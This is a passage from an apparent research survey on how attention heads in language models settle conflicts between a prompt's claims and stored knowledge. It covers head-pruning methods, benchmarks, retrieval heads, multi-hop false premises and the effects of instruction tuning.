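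Larger models also tended to follow the false CounterFact sentences less. *CUB* suggests that a bare sentence is too weak to override a firmly stored answer. The multi-agent procedure provides some support for this, since the 7B chat model judged only 11% of the conflicting CounterFact sentences relevant, compared with 76% of the conflicting passages from Natural Questions. Models sometimes rejected a CounterFact sentence as irrelevant because it was false, despite instructions not to judge its accuracy.

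A further reason is that the datasets differ in how much of their difficulty comes from conflict. Without any intervention, Qwen2.5 7B followed 96.6% of the gold CounterFact sentences but only 36.0% of the conflicting ones, a gap of 61 points. PH3 raised the conflicting score by 60 points. On Natural Questions, the model followed 71.7% of gold passages and 65.6% of conflicting ones, a gap of only 6 points. Most of its errors on this dataset occurred even when the passage gave the true answer, so they probably had more to do with finding the answer in the text than with conflict. Even a method that resolved every conflict could gain little on such a dataset.

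The conflicting passages from Natural Questions don't guarantee a knowledge conflict either. A language model proposed a wrong answer, which was swapped into the passage, but the questions weren't limited to those whose true answer each model had stored. PH3's small effect here agrees with the modest gain that Jin and colleagues found on unaltered Natural Questions passages, but neither result shows that the heads lose their influence on real conflicts in long passages. GPT-4.1 has much more room for improvement, since it followed 84.2% of gold passages but only 54.2% of conflicting ones. However, PH3 can't be applied to it because OpenAI doesn't give outside researchers access to its heads.

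### What counts as a conflict in DRUID

The DRUID column in the table is harder to interpret. *CUB* labels evidence as conflicting whenever it disagrees with the fact-checkers' verdict, regardless of what the model has stored. This includes all the insufficient evidence, which makes up 84% of the conflicting group. The correct response to insufficient evidence is None, so a model can score well on this group by answering None.

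When PH3 removed heads from the 7B chat model to strengthen its memory, the model's score on conflicting evidence rose from 57.1% to 81.4%, the highest in the benchmark, but its score on gold evidence fell from 87.8% to 3.1%. A model that always answered None would score about 84% on conflicting evidence and 0% on gold evidence. The removal therefore seems to have made the model answer None almost every time, so we can infer little from these scores about whether it relies on its memory or the passage.

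The same ambiguity affects the two large gains in the table. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the conflicting score rose by 29 points and the gold score fell by 21. In Qwen2.5 7B, the conflicting score rose by 27 points and the gold score fell by 8. More None answers would explain both results. The irrelevant scores for DRUID are also weak evidence because they come from only about 17 examples.

PH3's settings on DRUID hint at whether the heads found on CounterFact carry over. The benchmark's creators started with the memory heads and context heads they had found on CounterFact. They then used 198 examples from each dataset to choose which type to remove and how many. To make a model rely more on its prompt, one would normally remove memory heads. The table counts the models for which each choice worked best.

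| Heads removed to strengthen the prompt | CounterFact | Natural Questions | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory heads | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Context heads | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In four of the six models, the best way to increase the use of evidence on DRUID was to remove heads that had promoted the prompt's answer on CounterFact. This looks like the result in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, where two of four heads reversed roles between single sentences and paragraphs. Fouilhé and colleagues cite that reversal as a reason to doubt that changing a single head can steer a model reliably.

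But the DRUID settings are weaker evidence of a reversal. In Pythia and the 7B chat model, removing the context heads changed the scores on gold and conflicting evidence by 3 points or less, so the choice of list may be mostly noise. In the two 1.5B models the effects were larger, but the two scores moved in opposite directions, as they would if the models were answering None more or less often. Logit attribution on DRUID could test for a reversal, but only after identifying the passages that truly contradict a stored answer. Even then, it would measure the heads' effect on a verdict rather than on a name.

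### Invented and real subjects in memory

Pham and colleagues' experiments on conflicts inside a model's memory allow a comparison between invented people and real subjects. In both cases, the model has stored two rival answers and the prompt states neither. The real facts come from the DynamicQA dataset, but the researchers created those conflicts too, by training the models on contradictory texts.

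The experiments compared JuICE with two other methods that act on the heads supporting the rival answer. One sets those heads to zero, and the other replaces their outputs with those of a model trained without the contradictory texts. The table shows how often each method switched the model to the desired answer when applied to the 30 strongest heads.

| Model | JuICE, invented | JuICE, real | Replacement, invented | Replacement, real | Zeroing, invented | Zeroing, real |
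|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.0% | 77.7% | 68.1% | 47.8% | 64.6% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.5% | 57.3% | 80.5% | 52.6% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| OPT-2.7B | 99.4% | 68.4% | 97.8% | 61.1% | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.9% | 48.3% | 92.1% | 35.4% | 42.5% | 33.1% |

JuICE and replacement worked less well on real subjects than on invented ones in every model, but zeroing worked slightly better on real subjects in two models. Pham and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the drop, which is that fewer of the selected heads supported just one of the two answers for real subjects (5 to 11 on average) than for invented ones (7 to 14). The real names probably appeared many times in the models' original training data, which could lead more heads to support both answers.

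Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which checked only the first token of the answer for invented people but the whole name for real subjects. An intervention that produced the intended first token but a wrong later one would count as a success for invented people and a failure for real subjects. Scoring both sets the same way would show how much of the gap remains. Even a large remaining gap would be only indirect evidence about retrieved passages, where one of the answers comes from the text.

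### Retrieval heads

Researchers have separately studied which heads find information in long documents. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model answers a question about a short statement (the needle) hidden in a long, unrelated text. They ran about 600 tests per model with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, placing the needle at different depths.

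A head counts as copying a token if, while the model writes that token, the head attends most strongly to the same token in the needle. Its retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies:

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{\text{needle tokens copied by } h}{\text{all needle tokens}}.$$

Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if its average score is at least 0.1. In each model they studied, 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold. Head scores in a base model and its fine-tuned versions correlated above 0.8, so fine-tuning seems to preserve most of these heads.

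Removing the 50 highest-scoring retrieval heads cut every model's needle score to below 50 out of 100, while removing random heads lowered it much less. In one example, the needle described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best activity in San Francisco, but the model recommended visiting the Golden Gate Bridge once its retrieval heads were removed. Removing retrieval heads also lowered a Mistral chat model's question-answering score on recent news articles by up to 23.1%.

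The researchers deliberately chose needles and articles whose answers the models could not know. Their results show that these heads help a model find an answer in a long text, but not whether the heads also help it choose that answer over a conflicting one it has stored. The Golden Gate Bridge reply suggests that a model falls back on familiar associations when retrieval fails, but one example can't establish that.

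The active heads also change from token to token. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the same attention test at each step of an answer. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at a typical step, but 238 were active at least once. The researchers also measured the overlap between the active heads and a fixed list of the 20 highest-scoring heads overall, dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.35. It fell to 0.12 when they extended the list to 100 heads, which they took as evidence that even a longer list misses most of the active heads.

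An overlap of 0.12 means that the list of 100 heads contains nearly all 13 active heads, since the overlap would be only 13/100, or 0.13, if it contained all of them. Retrieval in this model appears to use different members of a fairly stable pool of about a tenth of its heads.

Lin and colleagues also found that removing the heads active at each step did far more damage than removing the same number from the fixed list. The comparison is biased towards the active heads, because the researchers chose them after seeing which token the model was about to write. Other heads partly compensated, much as backup heads do on short prompts. When the researchers removed five or more active heads, between 4.5 and 7 of the heads that took over were in the fixed top 20. But accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time they had removed 20 active heads.

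Strict copying is a poor guide when the answer is a paraphrase or a verdict, as in DRUID. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) therefore scores heads by how much attention the question pays to the relevant document, whether or not the model repeats its words. *DySCO* (2026) gives the score as

$$\text{QRScore}(h) = \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in d^*} \alpha^{(h)}_{i,j},$$

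where $q$ is the question, $d^*$ is the relevant document among many distractors, and $\alpha^{(h)}_{i,j}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$. The method usually keeps the top 1–2% of heads.

No known study measures how many retrieval heads are also context heads on short conflict prompts. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) comes closest, because it extracts separate circuits for answering from a passage and from memory. It finds that a few heads in the passage circuit attend mainly to the answer. The attention of a single such head can identify the text behind an answer well, but this does not establish that the head would favour the passage in a conflict.

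Overlap between the lists would not settle the question either, because both retrieval scores measure a head's attention rather than its effect on the answer. L10H7 in GPT-2 small attends strongly to "Google" in the iPhone prompt and lowers that word's score. If "Google" is the token it attends to most and the model still answers "Google", the copying test would count L10H7 as retrieving the word, even though the head was suppressing it. A useful comparison would therefore also measure whether each head raises or lowers the score of the passage's answer. Llama 2 7B would be a good model to start with, since Jin and colleagues have already ranked its heads on conflict prompts and Wu and colleagues have scored them on long texts.

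## Longer answers and multi-hop facts

The retrieval-head studies follow a model through a whole answer, whereas the conflict studies mostly score heads at one position, just before a one-word answer such as "Google". Scoring only that position leaves out names of several tokens. It can also miss heads that matter when a question needs another reasoning step, because those heads may act at an earlier position. No known experiment measures what the conflict heads do after an answer's first token, or removes them on a question that combines a false premise with a stored fact, so the evidence on longer answers and multi-hop facts is indirect.

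### Scoring a whole answer

Logit attribution compares a head's output with one vocabulary vector for each rival answer. Suppose a prompt says that the capital of India is New York, while the model has stored New Delhi. Both names begin with the token "New", so if we score only the first token, the gap for any head $h$ is

$$\Delta_h = o_h \cdot u_{\text{New}} - o_h \cdot u_{\text{New}} = 0.$$

When the two competing answers start with the same token, every head gets a first-token score of zero, whatever it does. First-token scores can also mislead when the answers start with different tokens. If the stored answer is Warsaw and the prompt gives New York, a head that raises "New" seems to support the prompt's answer, even if it would raise "New" just as much for New Zealand.

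The usual alternative is to add up the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which measures how much each word of the input contributes to an output, does this for an answer of $K$ tokens starting at position $T$:

$$g = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \log P(x_{T+k} \mid x_{<T+k}).$$

Each token's probability depends on the prompt and on the answer's earlier tokens. The table applies the formula to invented probabilities for the India prompt.

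| Answer | P("New") | P(second token after "New") | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.62 |
| New Delhi | 0.9 | 0.3 | −1.31 |

New York is twice as likely as New Delhi, and the whole difference comes from the second token. Logit attribution still works if we apply it one position later and compare the vectors for "York" and "Delhi". Both probabilities come from the same prediction, so the normalizing constant cancels in their ratio, and the log of that ratio is the difference between the two logits.

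The softmax normalizing constant doesn't cancel when comparing Los Angeles with New York. "Angeles" follows "Los" and "York" follows "New", so their probabilities come from separate runs with different constants. A head's contribution to the difference between the answers' summed log probabilities is then no longer a simple dot product. One can instead ablate the head and measure how much each answer's sum changes. This change is more informative than the sum, because each extra token can only lower the sum, which puts long names at a disadvantage.

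### Why later tokens may depend on other heads

The model usually has to choose an answer to write the first token of a name, but it may only have to finish the name after that. It can write "Angeles" after "Los" without using the question. Copying can also become easier partway through a name. When a question replaces the repeated sentence, an induction head at first has no matching phrase to continue. Once the model has written "New", the head can match it to "New" in the false statement and copy "York". A copying head could therefore matter a lot for the second token even if it matters little for the first.

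Copy suppression could change in a similar way. If L10H7 attends to "New" in the false statement, it lowers the logit of "New", the first token of both New York and New Delhi. If it attends to "York" one step later, it lowers the logit of "York", which favors New Delhi. These are predictions from how the heads behave on single tokens. They fit the finding that the active retrieval heads change from token to token, but that finding doesn't concern conflicts.

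Yu and colleagues came close to this problem because they counted city names in full sentences that the model wrote. But they shortlisted heads by the scores of city tokens and do not explain how they scored capitals that span several tokens, such as Buenos Aires. This affects L15H7 less than the shortlist, because they chose it from the shortlist by counting names in sentences. Counting names is also imperfect, since "The capital of Poland is Warsaw, not London" contains both cities.

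Recent work on longer outputs has not fully solved the problem. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies questions with several correct answers, which the model has to list without repeating itself. It finds that the next answer depends on both the subject and the answers already written, and examines how attention and the MLPs use these words to recall new answers and suppress old ones. But it reads only the first token of each answer, so it does not cover how the model completes names that span several tokens.

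*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* provides the nearest evidence on longer answers. It extracted its circuits by patching only the last position of short questions, then took one head from the passage circuit and used it to trace much longer answers:

1. For each token the model writes, find the sentence in the passage to which the head attends most strongly.
2. Rank these sentences by the head's attention.
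3. Delete the top sentences from the passage and measure how far the log-probability of the whole answer changes.

On 1,000 examples each from a news dataset and a set of long Natural Questions answers, deleting the sentences chosen by the head consistently had a large effect compared with deleting those chosen by other methods. A head found on short answers can therefore keep attending to the right source through a long one. The test removed sentences and left the head in place, so it doesn't show that the head causes the answer. The head also attended strongly to the altered answer in the passage even when the model answered from memory, so its attention doesn't indicate which source the model will use.

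The same study is weaker evidence about how memory competes with a passage. To make the models answer from memory, it replaced the answer in the passage with something unrelated, such as a dash. The memory circuit therefore comes from prompts without a plausible rival name. That circuit needed more than 30 heads, compared with about 10 for the passage circuit.

### Circuits that depend on position

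Automatic methods for finding circuits usually give each connection between two components one score, added up over all positions in the prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this causes. If a connection helps the answer at one position and hurts it at another, the effects cancel and the method may discard an important connection. A connection with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

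They measured both errors on the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 small. Allowing effects to cancel changed 17.1% of the connections in the top 1%, while drawing a different sample of sentences changed 3.9%. Favouring many small effects over one large effect changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between samples.

Scoring each position separately is easy if every prompt has the same length. For other prompts, Haklay and colleagues define a schema, which divides each prompt into labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be the subject, although they differ in length. The score of a connection $e$ between two spans is

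$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e'),$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts, $f_x(e)$ contains the matching token-level connections in prompt $x$, and $g_x$ estimates the effect of changing one of them. In words, the method adds up the effects within the spans and averages over the prompts. Effects can still cancel inside a span.

A language model can write the schema, especially if it also sees which tokens most influence the model under study. Haklay and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: the Mary-and-John sentences, prompts that call for a year later than a given one, and sentences that test for gender bias. In GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, the position-aware circuits reproduced the full model's answers with far fewer connections than the usual kind. On the Mary-and-John sentences in Llama 3 8B, the automatic schema worked slightly better than one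 people designed for GPT-2 small. Haklay and colleagues suggest that a schema should fit both the task and the model.

How much of the effect is lost by summing over positions also depends on the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that only 7–13% of the effect cancelled across positions on prompts with a repeated passage. Between 64% and 74% of it was at the position where the model makes its prediction, so summing lost fairly little.

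None of these tests involved a knowledge conflict. A schema could put "New York" and "London" in the same "false answer" span, which would help with prompts of varying length. But Haklay and colleagues score the model's output at the final position, so their method doesn't handle answers of several tokens. It also requires all prompts to have the same spans in the same order, so the repeated-sentence and question versions of the "Redefine" prompts would need separate schemas, and comparing their circuits would take an extra step.

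### A false premise and a stored fact

Suppose a prompt says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asks for the official language of the city it is in. To answer "Italian", the model must take the tower's location from the prompt and the language of Rome from memory. If it doesn't use the premise, it answers "French", and if it only copies from the prompt, it may answer "Rome". Asking for the local currency would not show whether the model used the premise, because France and Italy both use the euro.

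In most of the earlier conflicts, the prompt and the model's memory gave different answers to one question. Here they give different answers to the first step, and the model needs memory for the second step whichever first answer it uses. The intermediate answer, Rome or Paris, is called the bridge entity.

How removing heads affects the answer to this question depends on what those heads do. The table compares this question with the simpler question of where the tower is, assuming that each removal has its full effect.

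| Heads removed | Where is the tower? | What language do people speak there? |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that copy "Rome" from the prompt | Paris | French |
| Heads that recall only the tower's location | Rome | Italian |
| Heads that recall many kinds of fact | Rome | Unreliable, because the model can no longer recall Rome's language |
| Heads that lower the score of copied words | Rome | Possibly "Rome", because nothing holds back the copied word |

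Removing memory heads should therefore always favour the prompt on the one-step question, but it could help or harm on the two-step question. PH3 could cause this harm because it sets a head's output to zero at every position, so a head that recalls both locations and languages can't contribute to either step. A success rate measured on one-step questions would not show this.

Jin and colleagues chose simple recall so that reasoning ability would not affect their results, and they left reasoning with both sources to future work. In another experiment, they gave GPT-2 XL a true and a false statement about the same capital. It chose the true one 97.6% of the time, apparently by copying the answer from the prompt instead of recalling it. This suggests adding "The official language of Rome is Italian" to the Eiffel Tower prompt as a control. If a model without its memory heads fails on the original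 prompt but succeeds on this one, removing the heads probably damaged its recall of the second fact.

### When a model resolves each step

Research on two-step questions has mostly used facts the model has stored, with no false premise. Yang and colleagues (2024) studied how reliably models combine such facts without writing out the intermediate answer. According to the summary in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025), Yang and colleagues found that models do this better for some types of relation than for others.

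Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layers where each step of a multi-hop question happens. One of their questions is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for which the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They dropped a question like this if the model could answer it without the song's title or without the word "performer", since the model might be guessing a famous name or using a direct association. To see what a vector contains, they used Patchscopes, which copies the vector into a second prompt that asks the model to describe an unknown item. They then checked whether the description named the right entity.

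For questions the model answered correctly, the table gives the average layers at which the bridge entity first appeared at the end of "Imagine" and the final answer first appeared at the last token.

| Model | Layers in the model | Bridge entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
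| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |

Biran and colleagues conclude that the model resolves the first step in early layers, passes the result to the last token and then resolves the second step. But Patchscopes detected the bridge entity in only 46–75% of these cases, so the sequence is not visible for every question.

They also suggest that some answers are wrong because the first step finishes too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second step. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at layer 11.9 on average when the model failed, three layers later than when it succeeded. The bridge entity appeared later on failures in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA 2 13B.

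To test the idea, they copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gives the model more layers in which to finish. This could correct up to 66% of the failures, which is an upper limit because a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer.

Newer work supports this order for two steps but not for longer chains. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found strong evidence of the bridge entity by layer 5 at the words for the first relation. The final answer rose only after that, at the words for the second relation. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps from MQuAKE, the dataset where GPT-2 small recalled too few facts for a good test of boosting. The table shows their averages for Llama 3 8B, again for questions it answered correctly.

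| Steps | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On four-step questions, the final answer appeared before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention layers select among them. Early layers can produce noisy descriptions that happen to contain the right name, but the reversed order on four-step questions remained in this model after they filtered the noise. The layer numbers differ from those Biran and colleagues found for the same model, so these results are better evidence about order than about exact location.

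Broad recall would make the Eiffel Tower question harder. If "Eiffel Tower" brings up "French" directly, without going through Paris, the model can still reach the old answer after Rome replaces Paris. It would then need to suppress the direct association as well as accept the premise.

The order of the steps also affects which heads a search can find. If the model first brings "Rome" to the second mention of the tower and uses it there, the head that moves it writes to that position rather than to the last token. Logit attribution at the last token and PH3's path patching measure only direct effects, so both would give this head a score of zero even if the answer depends on it. Position-aware discovery could detect the head because it scores connections between positions, but no known study has applied it to a false premise combined with a stored fact.

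MLPs may also do much of the second step. Biran and colleagues examined which parts of the model favoured the predicted word at the last token. On correct answers, MLPs did so more often than attention in all six models, with shares of 68.5% and 28.8% in LLaMA 2 13B. A list of conflict heads would leave out the MLPs' contribution.

### Behaviour on counterfactual questions

The experiments closest to the Eiffel Tower question measure models' answers without examining their attention heads. Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 whether one event causes another after giving them a statement about a related cause. In one example, they told the models that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, then asked whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. The expected answer combines the false premise with stored knowledge about deserts and cacti.

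The models scored at least 90% when the statement agreed with what they had learned in training. They scored 60–75% when it added something new, such as a claim that rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables. When the statement contradicted what they had learned, accuracy fell to around 50%, the level expected from guessing. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not prevent the drop, and training it on 160 examples helped only slightly.

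This suggests that the models had difficulty combining the two sources, but a score near 50% on yes-or-no questions doesn't show why. A model could be guessing, or it could accept the premise on half the questions and ignore it on the rest. The cactus question also has a plausible direct answer, since heavy rain is bad for cacti whatever happens to deserts. A question with a different answer for each route, such as Italian, French and Rome, would distinguish these cases.

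Which step of the reasoning the premise changes may also matter. Yamin and colleagues distinguish premises that change the first step from those that change the second. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome changes the first step, and the premise is obviously relevant because the question mentions the tower. Their own example changes the second step by moving Paris to Italy, then asks which country the Eiffel Tower is in. They consider this kind harder because the model must recall that the tower is in Paris before it can identify the premise as relevant.

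A model's written reasoning can show where a stored fact enters its answer. *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge* (2024) replaced a fact in the supplied text with a false one. Whenever the model still gave the original answer, it had followed a correct sequence of steps but inserted the true fact from memory. For such answers, it would be best to measure the conflict heads at the point where the model writes that fact, because by the final answer it may only be repeating its own text.

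Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CofCA*, instead tested whether models can answer multi-step questions about altered passages. They had a language model replace the names and other key details in 300 Wikipedia passages, then paraphrased the result by translating it into Chinese and back. Each passage has a two-step, a three-step and a four-step question, with sub-questions for each step. GPT-4 matched the expected answer exactly on 53.1% of the two-step questions, compared with 69.9% on questions about real passages from HotpotQA, an existing multi-hop dataset.

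The comparison uses different questions for the real and altered passages, which could explain the whole gap, as Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) argue in *MemoReason*. Wu and colleagues also rewrote 300 HotpotQA passages, which allows a closer comparison, although they wrote new questions there too. GPT-4's score fell from 71.4% to 65.6% after the names changed and to 63.5% after the paraphrase. The total drop of about 8 points is roughly half the original gap.

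GPT-4 answered both sub-questions correctly for 48.6% of the two-step questions, but in a quarter of those cases it failed to combine the steps and got the full question wrong. It also answered 8% of all the two-step questions correctly despite getting at least one sub-question wrong, so a correct final answer does not always mean the model followed the intended steps.

Wu and colleagues told the models to answer only from the passage, which contains every fact they need, so CofCA does not test whether a model can combine its memory with the prompt. Removing memory heads could therefore improve scores on CofCA even if it made the Eiffel Tower question impossible to answer. Many of the rewritten facts are also about invented people, so the model has no stored answer for them to contradict.

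Combining two facts can be hard for a model of the size that most conflict studies use, even when both facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years, matched each person with someone else born in the same year, and asked for the birth year of one of the matches. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Other wordings and answer formats made no difference. If such a model fails the Eiffel Tower question, the false premise may not be the cause. Asking the same question with the tower in its real location would give a baseline, as long as the model can't answer it through the direct association between the tower and French.

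## Chat models and prompts framed as fiction

The main studies of conflict heads used base models, not chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions (instruction tuning). Dotsinski and colleagues are wary of extending their conclusions to tuned models, because tuning usually teaches a model to distinguish a user's possibly biased claims from its own output. The closest comparison so far found mostly the same heads involved before and after tuning, but it gave the tuned models plain text instead of the chat format they normally receive. Researchers have measured models' answers and some of their internal activity on prompts framed as fiction, but no known study has tested the conflict heads on such prompts.

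### What instruction tuning adds

Instruction tuning continues a base model's training on example conversations. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers that people prefer. The input also changes form, with a chat template marking where each message starts and which role it belongs to. The system role contains the developer's standing instructions, the user role contains the person's messages, and the assistant role contains the model's replies.

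For a base model, the iPhone prompt is a single text that repeats a sentence and stops before the last word. In the chat format, a user makes a claim about the iPhone and the model starts a separate reply, so copying the last word of the claim is no longer the obvious way to continue.

The example conversations also teach the model when to accept a user's claim. In some, the right reply relies on a document the user supplied, while in others it corrects the user's mistake. A false statement in a prompt could trigger either behavior, so only an experiment can show whether a tuned model follows such statements more or less often than its base version.

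### The same heads before and after tuning

Pandere and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of three models on ParaConflict facts with one-token answers. They used 764 facts for the Llama and Qwen models and 870 for Gemma. The table shows how often each version gave the prompt's answer.

| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Paragraph, base | Paragraph, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
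| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much more resistant to a single false sentence, but it gave them little protection against a false paragraph.

To see whether the same heads were involved, the researchers estimated how much a small change in each head's output would shift the gap between the two answers, then listed the ten most influential heads in each version. For both kinds of conflict, the lists for a base model and its tuned version shared eight to ten heads, whereas two random lists would rarely share more than one. Only two or three heads per family switched which answer they favoured.

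The connections between components changed more. Of the 50 strongest connections in each base model, 38 stayed in the top 50 after tuning in Llama, 35 in Gemma and 28 in Qwen. The researchers measured connections only for the one-sentence conflicts.

Replacing the outputs of five context heads with their averages made the base models follow the false sentence much less often. It also reduced how often the tuned models did so. The next table shows each fall in percentage points and as a share of the starting rate.

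| Model | Fall, base | Fall, tuned | Share of starting rate, base | Share of starting rate, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31 | 10 | 46% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41 | 12 | 64% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 83 | 34 | 95% | 92% |

There is good evidence that context heads still matter after tuning. The effect was almost as large in the tuned models as in the base models when measured as a share of how often each model followed the false sentence at the start. It was much smaller in percentage points, but the tuned models rarely followed the false sentence in the first place.

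It is less clear why tuning changed the answers so much. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning keeps the same heads and shifts their weight slightly towards memory. They measured each head's role with the index

$$S = \frac{c - m}{|c| + |m|},$$

where $c$ is the head's pull towards the prompt's answer and $m$ is its pull towards the stored one. The average index changed by less than 0.05 in every family, while the rate of following the false sentence fell by 41 to 50 points. The index can't detect a change in a head's overall strength. A head with pulls of 1 and 3 scores −0.5, and so does a head with pulls of 2 and 6. Memory heads may therefore have become stronger without any change in the index, but the shift could also come from MLPs or from heads outside the lists.

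Pandere and colleagues expect methods developed on a base model, such as PH3, to carry over to its tuned version. They did not test PH3 itself, and their comparison is narrow, since 70% of the Llama and Qwen prompts ask about an athlete's sport. In *CUB*'s tests on CounterFact, PH3 strengthened the prompt's influence about equally in the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B, but much less in the chat version of Qwen2.5 1.5B than in its base version. Minder and colleagues found a single direction in a specially trained Llama that also works in the ordinary chat version, so a shared control is possible in at least some models.

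### What the chat template changes

Pandere and colleagues gave both versions of each model the same tokens, with no chat template. Any difference between the versions therefore comes from the weights, but the tuned models did not run the way people use them.

A tuned model tested without its chat template can behave quite differently from the model that users see. *As a Language Model* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and tuned models on questions about themselves. Without the template, the tuned models' rate of disclaimers fell from 53% to 36%, and their rate of replies that described experiences rose from 1% to 15%. These questions did not involve knowledge conflicts.

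Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied retrieval, which is closer to what context heads do. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, they ran the needle-in-a-haystack test on eight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Most of the tuned models missed more of the hidden sentence than their base versions, and removing the chat template reduced the errors. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model reproduced 92.1% of the sentence's keywords with the template and 95.8% without it.

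The researchers then looked at one attention head per model as it wrote the first word of the answer. With the template, the head attended less to the user's text and more to the assistant's. They suggest that models learn this during tuning because they can answer many training questions from memory. When the researchers shifted attention back towards the user's text, the Llama model's score rose to 93.8%, less than half of the way to its score without the template, so attention seems to be only part of the explanation. They had also picked the head that attended most to the user's text without the template, so some drop in that attention was likely regardless of the template's effect.

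If context heads also attend less to a user's message, tuned models might follow false statements even less often in the chat format than they did in Pandere and colleagues' experiments. This is only a prediction, because in the needle test the model has no stored answer that competes with the one in the context.

The chat role that delivers a false claim also matters. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading paragraph, placed in the same user message as the question, in a separate user message, or in an assistant message. Among questions a model could answer correctly without the paragraph, they counted how often it chose the answer the paragraph supported.

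All four base models were misled most often when the paragraph was in the assistant message. After tuning, all but Qwen2.5 7B were misled most often when it was in its own user message. Most of the tuned models were misled 5 to 8 percentage points more often when the paragraph was in its own user message than when it was in the same message as the question, and a Mistral model was misled 22 points more often.

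This does not contradict the finding that tuning made models more resistant to a false sentence. The shift is in which placement misleads a given model most, and a model can become more sensitive to the user role while accepting fewer false claims overall. Han and colleagues also used a whole paragraph of misleading text, and the tuned models in the other study usually followed misleading paragraphs. As the text grew to two and then three paragraphs, the difference between the user and assistant roles shrank in most models.

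A study of attention heads that leaves out the chat roles can't detect their effects. Researchers could rank the heads again using the chat template, with the false statement in a user message in one run and in an assistant message in the other. This would show whether the role changes how strongly context heads copy the statement or whether other components account for the difference between roles.

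### Moving a head's output to another prompt

Even when a head clearly matters in a chat model, it can be hard to say what the head contributes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied four tests to heads in tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B:

1. Necessity: does removing the head damage the model's answers on one type of task more than on others?
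2. Readability: can a simple classifier identify the task from the head's output?
3. Repair: after the head is removed, does restoring its original output in the same prompt fix the damage?
4. Transfer to another prompt: does moving the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different operation make the model perform the original operation?

The tasks covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Suppose one clock-time prompt asks for 3:00 plus two hours and another asks for 3:00 minus two hours. If a head carries an instruction to add, copying its output from the first prompt into the second should shift the answer from 1:00 towards 5:00.

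In Qwen, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct clock time by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on the other tasks. L0H0 was the most important of the five. Restoring its output while the model processed the prompt reversed 82% of the effect of removing it, and a classifier could identify the task from the heads' outputs. L0H0 therefore seems to signal which operation the model should perform.

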